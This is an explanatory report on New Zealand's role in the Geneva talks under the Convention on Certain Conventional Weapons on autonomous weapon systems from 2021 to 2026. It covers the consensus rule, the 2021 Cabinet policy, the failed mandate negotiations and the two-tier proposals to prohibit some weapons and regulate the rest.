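# New Zealand in the CCW talks on lethal autonomous weapons, 2021 to 2026

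## The CCW, its consensus rule and New Zealand's 2021 policy

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts certain weapons because they cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Since 2014 its members have met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapon systems (AWS), which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. New Zealand is a member, and since November 2021 its stated aim in the talks has been a legally binding instrument that would prohibit some of these weapons and control the others. No such instrument exists yet. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the November 2026 talks ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty after Russia blocked formal negotiations, and that the 128 member countries will keep talking until 2028.

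One country could do that because of the way the CCW takes decisions.

### A framework with protocols attached

The convention's main text sets out general provisions, such as how a state joins. Its prohibitions are in separate protocols, each of which deals with one kind of weapon. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. Under Article 4 of the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980), a state that joins must accept at least two protocols and may accept more at any time. A protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have accepted it. Member states are therefore not all bound by the same protocols. In July 2023 the CCW had 126 member states, but only 97 of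 them had accepted the protocol on explosive remnants of war.

Any member may propose a protocol on a kind of weapon that the existing ones do not cover, which allowed members to take up autonomous weapons under the treaty. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is an encouraging precedent because it banned a weapon before anyone had used it. The attempts to ban landmines and cluster munitions are discouraging ones. Some members opposed each ban, and the governments that wanted them negotiated outside the UN, on landmines in 1997 and on cluster munitions in 2007 and 2008. *Majorities, Not Consensus* (Rosert, 2021) treats this history as a warning for the talks on autonomous weapons.

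Those talks began modestly. In 2013 CCW members asked their chairperson to convene an informal meeting of experts on "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS, and according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* there were three such meetings, in 2014, 2015 and 2016. In December 2016 the Fifth Review Conference, one of the roughly five-yearly meetings at which members review the treaty, replaced them with something more formal. Its decision, which the United Nations' *Final report* (2017) quotes, created an "open-ended" Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to every member. The name misleads a little: the people round the table are government delegations, and they speak for their governments. (New Zealand leaves out the word "lethal". Lethality is not a formal term in the law of armed conflict, and the MFAT's *New Zealand submission to the UN Secretary General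 on autonomous weapon systems* explains that the country's concern is with the use of force, whether or not it kills.)

The GGE's main early product was a set of eleven guiding principles, adopted in 2018 and 2019. In them, states agreed that international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies fully to lethal autonomous weapons, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and that the CCW is an appropriate place to deal with the subject. The principles do not define an autonomous weapon or specify how much human control an attack requires, or what kind. They are not binding and contain no prohibitions. Governments content with existing law and governments that wanted a ban could both accept all eleven, which is presumably why the group was able to adopt them.

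### What consensus means and where it comes from

The text had to be of that kind because the GGE works by consensus. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, by the UN disarmament officials Ebo and Prizeman (2026), describes consensus as the absence of a formal objection, and a request for a vote counts as an objection. This is weaker than unanimity, because a state can dislike a paragraph, let it pass and record its reservations afterwards. But one state's objection stops the decision, however many states support it.

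In a hypothetical case, a draft GGE report contains the sentence "The Group recommends that negotiations on a protocol begin next year." Ninety delegations support it, twenty stay silent and one objects. The chair cannot settle the matter by majority, so either someone finds wording the objector will tolerate, or the sentence is removed and all 111 delegations adopt the report without it. The adopted report would not show that ninety governments had wanted the sentence, or how many of the silent twenty were relieved to lose it. Ebo and Prizeman point out that states can "hide behind" the one delegation that breaks consensus. A CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it, so an objector can keep the others from an agreement it would have been free not to join.

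It is not clear that anything obliges the CCW to work by consensus. The treaty provides for majorities in one place, where the UN Secretary-General must convene a conference on a proposed protocol if a majority of members, and at least eighteen, want one. Under Article 8, new protocols "shall be adopted in the same manner as this Convention". This wording does not mention consensus and points towards it only indirectly, because states adopted the convention without a vote in 1980.

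According to Rosert, the delegates did not vote that year because they could not agree on how to vote. Tim Caughley, then a fellow at the UN's disarmament research institute, gave a compatible account in Disarmament Insight (2011). He wrote that the states opposed to a strict consensus rule allowed the convention to be adopted because they had few objections to its terms, but reserved their position on the principle.

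The rules of procedure do little to clarify the ambiguous clause in Article 8. Rule 34 in the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) only requires the conference to "take decisions in accordance with Article 8". Other rules require the president to put certain motions to the conference "for decision immediately", but no rule sets the majority needed to pass them. Caughley noted that the 2011 conference had the same rules.

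CCW practice is firmer evidence of the consensus rule. The United Nations' *Final Document* (1996) of the first Review Conference records that states adopted the blinding laser protocol, the amended mines protocol and the final declaration "by consensus". Under the mandate that members agreed in 2023, which the United Nations (2025) reproduces, the GGE is also to formulate elements of an instrument "by consensus".

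Caughley and Rosert disagree about how far consensus is binding. Caughley considered it settled for adopting a protocol but doubtful for lesser decisions, such as which of two competing drafts to work from. Rosert regards it as a tradition in both cases. The brief cites a 1995 opinion of the UN Office of Legal Affairs that the non-decision of 1980 created no rule and that the conference is free to choose another procedure. It recommends a two-thirds majority as the fallback when consensus fails. Rosert adds that a majority of states would be a quorum for making the change. This argument looks weak, because a quorum in the 2006 rules is the number of states that must take part, and the rules don't specify how many must then agree. To abandon consensus, a conference would first have to decide how to take that decision, and a state opposed to the change could insist on consensus there as well.

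Consensus in the CCW is best understood as a long practice based on an ambiguous clause. The text supports it more strongly for protocols than for anything else. New Zealand later said more about whether consensus should be kept.

### The Cabinet minute of 16 November 2021

New Zealand had not always wanted new law. According to a critical article on the news site Scoop, its disarmament minister said in April 2019 that "international law already sets limits" on these weapons and that the country would focus on using existing law to keep humans in control. The Conversation reported that by August 2021 a later minister, Phil Twyford, was hosting an event on the subject at parliament and warning of warfare "delegated to machines".

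The foreign ministry commissioned a survey that year to inform the national position, as MFAT's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* records. Twyford cited it as evidence of widespread public opposition to the use of autonomous weapons in war, and of strong support for government action to "ban or limit" them, in The Conversation's paraphrase. This helped the case for acting, but people who want a total ban and people who want a few restrictions can both support such action, and Cabinet had to choose between the two.

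The Cabinet External Relations and Security Committee made New Zealand's policy on autonomous weapons on 16 November 2021, at a meeting chaired by the prime minister, Jacinda Ardern. The two-page minute, the New Zealand Cabinet's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) (ERS-21-MIN-0046), separates what ministers "noted" from what they "agreed", and the policy is among the points they agreed.

The most consequential point ministers noted was that autonomous weapons lie on a spectrum, from "existing acceptable systems" to future "fully" autonomous ones intended to operate completely outside human control. Risk generally rises toward the fully autonomous end. Having accepted that some existing autonomous weapons are acceptable, ministers could hardly ask for a ban on the whole category, and they did not. They agreed to look for "appropriately nuanced" prohibitions, controls and restrictions, with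 different measures for different points on the spectrum.

They also noted that some of these weapons offer potential military benefits, and that New Zealand's close military partners are among those pursuing them. In the first point of the agreed policy, ministers again cited these benefits, finding an urgent need for new rules and limits, "including to enable the realisation of their potential military benefits". This language is unusual for disarmament, and the idea seems to be that rules would define the acceptable uses and so make them safer to adopt. The Cabinet paper behind the minute, *Autonomous weapons systems*, pairs national security with the positive use of new technologies, including artificial intelligence. The minister's public statement, carried by Inside Government, also mentioned defence partners and a tech sector free to pursue peaceful AI. The minute does not mention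 interoperability, the ability of New Zealand's forces to operate alongside those of its partners, by name, but a small country whose partners are acquiring autonomous weapons has an obvious reason to prefer rules those partners could accept.

According to the minute, New Zealand "will advocate for a legally-binding instrument". It will also support interim steps such as guidelines, declarations or norms, as long as these do not prejudice later binding measures.

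Ministers wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons "not sufficiently predictable or controllable to meet legal or ethical requirements". This test goes further than existing law, because a weapon that its commander could use lawfully might still fail on ethical grounds. Ministers deferred deciding how predictable a weapon must be, and much of New Zealand's work in Geneva from 2022 to 2024 went into that kind of detail. For all other autonomous weapons, ministers wanted controls or positive obligations that would keep sufficient human control or oversight "throughout the lifecycle of the weapon system", from design onwards. They also backed efforts to strengthen weapons reviews, the legal checks that a state makes of its own new weapons.

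Ministers also agreed to seek a "forward-leaning mandate" for a refreshed GGE at the Sixth Review Conference, which was a month away. This could mean a mandate to negotiate a treaty or merely to draft something, so New Zealand's diplomats could settle for less without breaching their instructions. A few countries prevented progress on autonomous weapons at the conference, and Human Rights Watch (2021), which campaigns for a treaty, blamed the consensus rule.

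The minute contains no view for or against the consensus rule, but it does give New Zealand a way around it. Ministers agreed that New Zealand would "remain open to other opportunities to make progress", and would try to lead a coalition of states, experts and civil society groups both within the CCW and in "any other credible fora that emerge". People in the field would have understood what other forums might mean, because the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions were negotiated outside the CCW. The wording commits New Zealand to joining a credible forum if one appears, but not to starting one.

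### The campaign's criticisms

Twyford released the policy on 30 November 2021. RNZ's *Government keen to play lead role in banning and regulating killer robots* (2021) presented it as support for a treaty banning killer robots, which the article defined as weapons able to select and kill people. Cabinet defined the weapons more broadly, since a "target" may be an incoming missile, but sought a narrower ban. The Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots still welcomed the policy. In Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Policy Welcome At Critical Juncture*, its coordinator, Edwina Hughes, called it "a good basis to move forward" and praised the work of getting the whole government and the tech industry to agree on it.

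The campaign had three criticisms, however, and the minute bears out most of what lies behind them.

It correctly objected that the policy's text contains no ban on systems that target people. Cabinet's prohibition depends on how far humans can predict and control a weapon, not on what it targets. A reliable, well-supervised system that targeted people would therefore face controls but not a ban. A government could still use the word "ethical" to argue that no machine that selects people for attack can ever meet ethical requirements. In the minute, ministers neither adopted that argument nor ruled it out.

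The campaign also wanted a domestic law. New Zealand had a precedent in its nuclear-free legislation of the 1980s, and a statute on autonomous weapons would not have needed the consent of other states at the CCW. The minute does not mention legislation. Apart from an informal working group of officials to fill in the details, every agreed point concerns what New Zealand will seek or support internationally. In 2022 the ministry set up a group that also included outside experts. Pennington reported in 2025 that the ministry had ended the group in 2024 after just a few meetings, though MFAT describes the meetings as "currently paused".

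The remaining criticism was that interim measures could help governments that oppose a treaty, because they can sign a declaration and then present it as all that the problem requires. Cabinet apparently saw this risk, since it specified that interim steps must be without prejudice to binding ones, but that condition applies only to New Zealand. In early 2024 New Zealand endorsed a US-led political declaration on the military use of AI and autonomy. MFAT describes voluntary initiatives of this sort as interim measures on the path to legally binding rules, but other states can endorse the same declaration without seeing it as a step towards such rules.

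## The Sixth Review Conference, December 2021

### The expert session of 2–8 December

Sixteen days after the Cabinet meeting, the GGE opened its last session before the Review Conference. It had already met in August and September, according to UNODA. The December session brought the year's total to twenty days, more than in any earlier year. Its mandate was running out, and states expected it to recommend what should follow.

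The chair, Ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve of Belgium, had circulated a draft report on 22 November. Bruun, in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, a yearbook chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes the chair's plan as gradual. The Review Conference would put the group's progress so far into a political declaration, which has no legal force, and adopt a new mandate to work towards an "instrument on the regulation of weapons systems". According to *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021), by the international campaign Stop Killer Robots, the proposed mandate was to "negotiate an instrument", and the draft had two tracks, one for systems that states considered unacceptable and one for systems that needed regulation to keep them under human control.

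This was close to what New Zealand's ministers had just agreed to seek. The word "instrument" was ambiguous, because diplomats also use it for documents without legal force. But the group had only ever held discussions, so negotiating anything would have been new.

New Zealand had been working on the content since before it had a Cabinet policy. With Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland, Luxembourg and Mexico, it signed a joint submission on what the group might recommend, and Ireland spoke for the seven in August. Bruun cites their paper for the argument that complying with IHL takes value judgements which people cannot hand over to machines, and for the idea of a responsible human chain of command and control. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* also lists a written contribution from New Zealand alone for the September session. (Reaching Critical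 Will is the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, a member of the campaign.)

On the first day, India, Turkey and the United States argued that the chair's draft declaration was premature because it went too far and did not use language states had already agreed by consensus. They wanted it based on texts such as the eleven guiding principles. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland and Mexico replied that a declaration that only repeated the principles would not reflect the progress of recent years.

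Delegations split along different lines over the mandate. Bruun reports that the group largely supported a broader one, and several delegations wanted it to provide for negotiating a binding instrument. Others worried that the word "instrument" prejudged the outcome. Russia opposed the chair's proposal entirely and asked for a roll-over, which would renew the group's 2019 mandate unchanged.

Pecsteen issued revised drafts on 6 and 7 December and a final one on 8 December, the last day of the session. According to Stop Killer Robots, the substantive content was removed that day, and the report the group adopted contained no recommendation on a future mandate. New Zealand spoke on all five days of the session. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists New Zealand as speaking twice on the last day and Russia about fifteen times.

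The deleted material survived in a chair's summary. Boulanin, in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, SIPRI's chapter for the following year under the same title, writes that Pecsteen had no choice but to turn his draft into this summary, issued under his sole responsibility and annexed to the report. The change of status mattered a good deal because delegates at the next meeting can cite a report adopted by consensus as something every government accepted, while a chair's summary is one ambassador's account, which any government can disown. At the Review Conference the following week, Russia objected even to references to the summary.

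### Who blocked the report

Stop Killer Robots blamed the conference's failure on "a small group of states – including the US, UK, India and Russia". Boulanin attributes much of it to Russia and "a handful of other delegations", India and Cuba in particular. Both name Russia and India, but only Stop Killer Robots names the US and UK, which are close partners of New Zealand.

The campaign published its account the day after the session. The account is first-hand, since the campaign's representatives attended and spoke, but it was also written to rally support before the Review Conference, and it leaves out what the four countries objected to. Boulanin was further removed from the events, and the chapter cites Bruun and a Reaching Critical Will report from the Review Conference for the group's failure to adopt a substantive report. Boulanin was also writing after the 2022 sessions, in which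 Russia, Cuba and to some extent India again resisted most of the chair's text, and this may have affected which countries stood out to Boulanin.

Bruun's account is the best supported, since it ties objections to particular proposals and cites UN recordings by date and meeting. It supports including the United States, which opposed the declaration as drafted. But the United States was also promoting a code of conduct that year, so it wanted some kind of outcome, whereas Russia wanted the old mandate back. The evidence against the United Kingdom is weaker, because Bruun lists it among the states that warned against premature regulation but not among those that opposed the draft declaration.

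The two lists probably differ because the campaign was naming governments that obstructed regulation, while Boulanin was explaining why the chair had no text to adopt. Nobody can say whether the United States or the United Kingdom would have blocked the report alone. Under the consensus rule, they did not have to decide whether to block it, because Russia was already objecting. This is the sort of cover that Ebo and Prizeman describe.

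### New Zealand's statements at the conference

The Review Conference met in Geneva from 13 to 17 December under Ambassador Yann Hwang of France. It opened with a general exchange of views, then divided its work between two committees. Main Committee I reviewed the treaty and its existing protocols, and Main Committee II dealt with autonomous weapons. New Zealand spoke in the general exchange and in both committees. UNODA lists no working paper from New Zealand for the conference.

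New Zealand gave its general statement on the first afternoon, directly after Russia's. It lasted about four and a half minutes, according to the log of the United Nations' *6th Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2021). The next day Acheson (2021) summarised one of New Zealand's arguments in *Advancing work against weapons at the CCW Review Conference*, an editorial in Reaching Critical Will's daily *CCW Report*. New Zealand argued that states had created the CCW as a "dynamic treaty" that would respond to changes in international security, weapons, and public opinion about what civilians and combatants should have to endure. The argument supports using the convention as designed and counters Russia's position that existing law is enough.

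Acheson then writes, more sharply, that the CCW cannot be a place where states open talks on the most urgent weapons issues and then prove unable to finish them. This line should be attributed to Acheson, who credits only the "dynamic treaty" sentence to New Zealand and ends the same paragraph with a demand that is plainly Acheson's own. The line may paraphrase the New Zealand delegate, since it follows from the argument and the next sentence begins "In this same context, Mexico argued", but it is not a quotation. Attributing it to New Zealand would suggest that the delegation questioned on the first day whether the CCW was a suitable forum at all, which the "dynamic treaty" sentence does not support.

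Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the Sixth CCW Review Conference* shows only that New Zealand spoke in each of the two main committees on 14 December. In Main Committee I, the disputes were over incendiary weapons, cluster munitions, explosive weapons and mines other than anti-personnel mines. Acheson (2021), in *Bracketing human suffering and gender diversity*, describes how Panama also proposed a paragraph there on the participation of women, then accepted weaker wording from Russia for the sake of agreement. A few hours later Russia called for the whole paragraph to be deleted, and Ireland had to ask whether Russia was really proposing to delete its own text, which it was. Panama's concession had not secured Russia's agreement, because in negotiation by consensus a state can still object to a paragraph after others have accepted its wording.

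Some accounts of the conference overstate what New Zealand wanted. Klare (2022), in *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*, names Austria and New Zealand among the countries that had called for a total ban, but New Zealand's Cabinet had decided a month before the conference not to seek one. Human Rights Watch (2021) more accurately counts New Zealand among forty states that had called for new law to "ban and restrict" these weapons.

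### The mandate for 2022

The GGE had made no recommendation, so the conference had to produce a mandate itself. Delegations negotiated most of it informally and in private, and the chair of Main Committee II put a revised text before the committee on Thursday 16 December. Acheson (2021) reports in *Multilateralism vs. consensus in the quest for a mandate* that nearly every delegation that spoke regretted the text's lack of ambition and said it would join a consensus only in a spirit of compromise. Austria, however, warned that such a broad mandate could lead to protracted discussion, and found the logic of "something being better than nothing" unconvincing on this subject.

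The conference adopted the mandate anyway. The United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) contains the full wording, which centrally instructs the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". Cabinet's phrase "forward-leaning mandate" sets no fixed standard for judging this wording, but the chair's draft from the week before was more forward-leaning.

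The largest loss was the word "negotiate". A group told to negotiate is supposed to end with an agreed text, so a state that prevents one visibly stops the group from doing its job. The mandate instead told the group to "consider proposals", which it could do without agreeing on a text. "Elaborate" is somewhat stronger, since it means working something out in detail, but the words "by consensus" come straight after it. Consensus also appears in the clauses on how the group conducts its work, adopts its report and chooses its chair. A state that wanted no result could therefore object to each measure as it came up, and later to the report as a whole.

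The conference also settled for "possible measures" instead of the "instrument" Pecsteen had proposed. The phrase could cover a treaty, a code of conduct or a list of good practices. The mandate also includes "other options related to the normative and operational framework", meaning the rules on these weapons and the ways armed forces apply them. Much of this was already in the 2019 mandate. When the group listed the options it had discussed in 2022, one was that no further legal measures were needed.

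One part of the text still helped supporters of a treaty. In considering measures, the group was to take into account "the example of existing protocols within the Convention". Those protocols are legally binding, but the group did not have to follow their example. Eleven states nevertheless submitted a "Draft Protocol VI" the next year, and New Zealand joined twenty-two others in a separate working paper. Klare reports experts as saying that the text was no mandate for substantive work on a binding measure. That seems slightly too harsh, since the group was free to discuss a protocol, though it had no duty to produce one.

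A smaller change came between Thursday's draft and the final text. The draft had the group building on recommendations and conclusions "contained in the reports of" the GGE, while the final text refers only to those "of" the GGE. Pecsteen's summary was an annex to one of those reports, so the edit made it harder to claim that the new work should build on his summary. Russia's objections to any mention of the summary may be the reason for the edit, though Acheson does not explain it.

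The mandate also kept the word "lethal", which New Zealand leaves out. It called for expertise on "legal, military, and technological aspects" without mentioning ethics, although Cabinet had wanted to prohibit weapons that fail ethical as well as legal requirements. Ethics does appear in the paragraph after that, which lists "relevant ethical perspectives" among the things that should guide the group.

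The conference gave the group ten days for this work in 2022, half of what it had used in 2021, and made the meetings subject to available resources. Boulanin concludes that the new mandate mainly renewed the previous one with minor adjustments. If so, the outcome was much closer to what Russia had asked for in the GGE than to the chair's proposal or to what New Zealand's ministers are likely to have meant by "forward-leaning".

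### The statement of the sixteen

On 17 December, Switzerland (2021) gave a joint statement on the result for sixteen countries, including New Zealand. The others were Brazil, Chile, Mexico, South Africa, Norway and nine members of the European Union (Austria, Belgium, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden). They said that the end of the GGE's work the week before had "disappointed us deeply", and that the mandate for 2022 "should have been clearer and more ambitious". They warned that, at the present rate, technology risked overtaking the talks.

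In their best-known passage, the sixteen said that nobody should abuse the forum's "consensus practice", and that a state should fall back on it to defend its own position only "responsibly and seldom", after trying everything else. Boulanin reads this as condemning Russia without naming it. Russia's conduct over the two weeks makes that plausible, but the wording covers any state that blocks, and Human Rights Watch held Russia, the United States, India and Israel primarily responsible for the lack of negotiations. The sixteen also called consensus a practice and not a rule, which fits the legal history, but they did not base any argument on the difference or challenge the veto itself.

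Much of the rest is conciliatory. The sixteen welcomed the continuation of the GGE and promised to spare no effort in it. They conceded that consensus on which weapons to regulate, and how, had "not necessarily emerged yet". They said it was in everyone's interest to show that the CCW could produce results.

The sixteen states did not call for a treaty, probably because only six of them were on Human Rights Watch's list of states seeking new law: Austria, Brazil, Chile, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa. On substance, they went no further than saying that weapons which cannot be used in compliance with IHL are "de facto outlawed", a point on which agreement was already forming. Cabinet's policy went further on both the treaty and the substance. The statement is good evidence that New Zealand found the mandate inadequate and objected to the way some states used consensus, but it understates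 what New Zealand wanted instead of that mandate.

Brazil, Chile and Mexico, three of New Zealand's partners in the seven-state paper, made a further statement that day indicating that they were willing to consider a route outside the CCW. New Zealand did not join the statement. The Stop Killer Robots campaign nonetheless placed New Zealand among the leaders of such a move. Its *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails* calls an external process "now likely" just before mentioning Twyford's call for new international law. Twyford had made that call, and Cabinet had left other forums open, but the prediction was the campaign's own.

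## New Zealand and the two-tier approach, 2022 to 2024

The GGE first met under its 2022 mandate from 7 to 11 March. Acheson (2022) reported in *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons* that Russia blocked the session from running formally, and delegates spent the last three days in informal meetings. On the final day, Switzerland presented a paper on behalf of 23 states, including New Zealand. Switzerland (2022) described the paper as a set of "sign posts" for assessing past and future proposals and said it did not exclude any of them.

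### The paper of the 23

The GGE on LAWS's *Working paper* (2022, WP.4) follows what delegates came to call the two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Under the paper, the GGE would commit to work towards prohibiting systems "not sufficiently predictable or controllable to meet legal requirements". New Zealand's Cabinet had used almost the same words four months earlier, so New Zealand may have helped to draft the sentence, although both texts could draw on phrases already in use in Geneva.

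Cabinet's version was stricter because a weapon could be banned on ethical grounds alone. In WP.4, only the legal requirements decide which weapons are banned, and states are merely to pursue the ban "in a manner that addresses ethical imperatives". This wording was presumably easier for 23 governments to sign.

For other autonomous weapons, the paper gives examples of possible limits, without figures. States could restrict the types of target and the duration, geographical area and scale of a weapon's use. They could require enough interaction between human and machine for someone to oversee the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off. They could also set procedures to keep operators informed and able to act.

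The 23 states wanted "multilaterally agreed rules, limits and other measures", which need not be binding. They did not call for a treaty, probably because the signatories included Belgium, Ireland, Luxembourg and Switzerland, none of which Human Rights Watch had counted among the states seeking new law. The 23 states agreed that voluntary measures could not replace international rules, and warned that the CCW would remain a viable forum only if the talks produced something substantive.

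### The proposals New Zealand did not sign

New Zealand sponsored no other GGE working paper from 2022 to 2024, although its ministers had wanted it to lead a coalition. Other states submitted more than twenty in the same period.

New Zealand's absence from one of those papers, the *Roadmap Towards a New Protocol on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), is surprising. Ten of the states behind WP.4 submitted the roadmap to the GGE on LAWS. They repeated much of WP.4 and then asked the GGE to recommend a mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument, which was also New Zealand's aim. The roadmap's treatment of human control may have put New Zealand off. The ten states wanted "meaningful human control" over every weapon with autonomous functions. They held that a weapon falls outside such control if its operator relies on it to select and use lethal force against targets that nobody identified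 before activation. That would rule out many weapons, including some that New Zealand's Cabinet had accepted.

New Zealand also did not sponsor the Draft Protocol VI, which had fourteen sponsors by May 2023. John Borrie of the New Zealand delegation gave a general reason that month, telling the GGE that none of the past year's proposals "yet represents a comprehensive solution", though he said they showed constructive engagement (Borrie, 2023).

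Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden submitted their own two-tier proposal in July 2022, *Working paper* WP.7 (GGE on LAWS, 2022). They would outlaw only "fully autonomous" lethal weapons "operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command". The campaign group Article 36 called this prohibition "fantastical". Probably no armed force would want such a weapon, so the ban alone would achieve very little. But the seven states would permit other autonomous weapons only if humans had "sufficient assurance" that the weapons would act foreseeably. An unpredictable weapon could escape the ban and still fail that condition. WP.7 and WP.4 therefore differ less in practice than their prohibitions suggest, although WP.7 has more exceptions. For instance, it requires that humans be able to deactivate a weapon "unless technically not feasible".

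The US-led proposals were further from New Zealand's policy. In 2022 the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom put forward a paper of "Principles and Good Practices", which appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2022 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2022). Switzerland told its sponsors that voluntary measures could supplement binding rules but not replace them. The US delegation answered that IHL had developed in the past through non-binding documents.

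The same six states submitted *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023) to the GGE on LAWS the following March. Much of it resembles WP.4. States would develop autonomous weapons only if their effects in attacks "are capable of being anticipated and controlled", and would consider limits on targets, duration, area and scale. However, Article 7 provides that the articles "neither create, nor authorize derogation from, any legal obligation", whereas New Zealand wanted new obligations. Poland joined the sponsors in 2023, and Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2024) shows that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had joined by 2024. New Zealand did not join, although the sponsors included its closest military partners.

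### An illustration: a ship and a drone

Two imaginary weapons, both of kinds that already exist, serve as an illustration. One is a ship's missile defence system that, once the crew switches it on, detects incoming missiles and fires at them without further orders. The other is a drone that patrols an area of 500 square kilometres for six hours and attacks any vehicle that matches its stored profile of a tank.

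The ship's captain can predict what the missile defence will do. It fires at small, very fast objects that approach within a few kilometres, and on the open sea almost nothing but a missile fits that description. The crew can also switch it off. Because they can anticipate and control its effects, the missile defence calls for regulation rather than prohibition, and most of the WP.4 limits are easy to apply. The crew can set it to engage missiles but not aircraft, confine it to the ship's surroundings and use it only under threat. Timely intervention is harder because an interception may last only a few seconds, so the most important decision is whether to switch the system on. In a crowded strait under an air route, the captain would have to reconsider that decision.

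The drone's commander knows what kind of object it will attack, but not which one, where or when, or who will be nearby. A tank on an empty road at launch may be beside a market four hours later, or its crew may have surrendered. If the enemy jams the radio link, nobody can call the drone back. The commander cannot anticipate or control the effects, so this use of the drone should fall under the prohibition in WP.4. The ban in WP.7 would not cover it, because a commander launched the drone and it was never completely outside human control.

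Suppose the commander now applies the WP.4 limits. The flight lasts fifteen minutes over two square kilometres of desert that scouts have just checked, the drone may attack once, and an operator watches over a working link. The case for prohibition largely disappears, though the drone has not changed. The limits therefore help determine which uses the ban covers, as well as regulating the weapons outside it. This complicates a ban on "systems", since most of the disagreement will be about flights between fifteen minutes and six hours, and WP.4 does not specify which of these flights the ban covers.

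New Zealand has a practical interest in which systems are banned or regulated. Its Defence Force uses AI to launch decoys automatically against torpedoes and missiles, according to RNZ's *New Zealand continues to call for ban on war robots* (2024).

### What the GGE kept

Ambassador Flávio Damico of Brazil, who chaired the talks in 2022 and 2023, twice tried to get both tiers into an agreed report. Stop Killer Robots' *Russia leads an assault on progress at UN discussions* (2022) describes how the July 2022 attempt failed. Damico's draft contained prohibitions and regulations, and Russia objected to both all week. At 17:15 on the last day, Damico produced a version with neither. Russia then demanded that civil society groups leave the room. New Zealand was among more than a dozen states that resisted, and Damico refused to expel the groups. The delegates accepted the text at 22:00.

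In that text, which the United Nations published in August, the two tiers appear only in a list of options that delegations had discussed, as an option that "prohibits and regulates on the basis of IHL". The group did recognise two points that were already law: that a state is responsible for its wrongful acts involving these weapons, and that the people who plan and conduct attacks must comply with IHL.

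On 15 May 2023, Borrie opened New Zealand's part in the next attempt by saying that it wanted "guard rails" on autonomous weapons, not just "an ambulance at the bottom of the cliff" after their use had spread. Borrie said this required "an appropriate mix of binding international prohibitions and regulation". Borrie thought the two-tier approach was gradually clarifying what states could usefully prohibit and regulate, even if they did not yet agree on "the colour and the shape". But Borrie said outsiders could not see this progress in the group's recent reports, and asked for a substantive report based on Damico's new draft.

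That draft, *Report of the 2023 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (GGE on LAWS, 2023), would have barred states from deploying or using weapons whose effects in attacks "cannot be anticipated and controlled" as IHL requires. It also provided for limits on targets, duration, area and scale, for humans to be able to interrupt a weapon where feasible, and for states to report and investigate incidents.

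The GGE on LAWS adopted much less in its *Rapport du Groupe d’experts gouvernementaux sur les technologies émergentes* (2023). Under the report, states must not use these weapons "if they are incapable of being used in compliance with international humanitarian law", in the English wording quoted in Article 36's *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* (2023). The report leaves out the test of anticipating and controlling effects and the ban on deployment. It keeps the limits on targets, duration, area and scale, but only as steps that states "should" take where necessary. It recognises a need to keep control over the weapons and recommends training for operators, but omits the human ability to intervene and deactivate them, which WP.4 had included.

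CCW members agreed the mandate for 2024 to 2026 that November, in talks that Reaching Critical Will says took place behind closed doors. According to the United Nations report of the meeting, the GGE was to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". It was to meet for ten days a year, finish preferably before the end of 2025, and report to the Seventh Review Conference. The mandate restored the word "instrument", which states had dropped in 2021, and gave the group a text to produce. States left the form of the instrument open with the phrase "without prejudging its nature", so the elements could end up in a treaty or a political declaration. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP, 2024) reported that states were already interpreting the mandate differently in March 2024. The group did not adopt its final report until 4 September 2026, its chair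 told a preparatory meeting (United Nations, 2026).

### After the change of government

New Zealand changed government in late 2023, and the new ministers reconfirmed the policy on autonomous weapons in January 2024. The delegation announced this to the GGE in a statement that the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade published without a date. Its references to a new chair and a new mandate place it in the session of 4–8 March 2024, probably on 4 March, when Stop Killer Robots (2024) also spoke. In *CCW Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, another undated statement from later that year, the ministry's Jikita de Schot looked back on the year's first session and an April conference in Vienna, so the statement belongs to the session of 26–30 August. Article 36's *No reason to delay negotiations* (2024) shows that general statements were under way on 26 August.

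In both statements New Zealand sought a "new, specific prohibition" on weapons unable to comply with IHL, including any whose effects "cannot be anticipated or controlled", and regulation of the rest. In 2021 and 2022 the phrase had been "predictable or controllable". The newer wording is close to that of the US-led draft articles and Damico's draft, and it also appears in the GGE on LAWS's later *Rolling text* (2025). New Zealand was thus asking for a binding rule in terms its partners had already accepted in a non-binding one, which seems a sensible way to narrow the disagreement.

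The March statement also welcomed "convergence of support for a two-tier approach" as reflected in the 2023 report. This was a generous reading of the report, which had kept the structure of the approach but little of its content. The group Article 36 had warned that the shared label "can mask wide differences".

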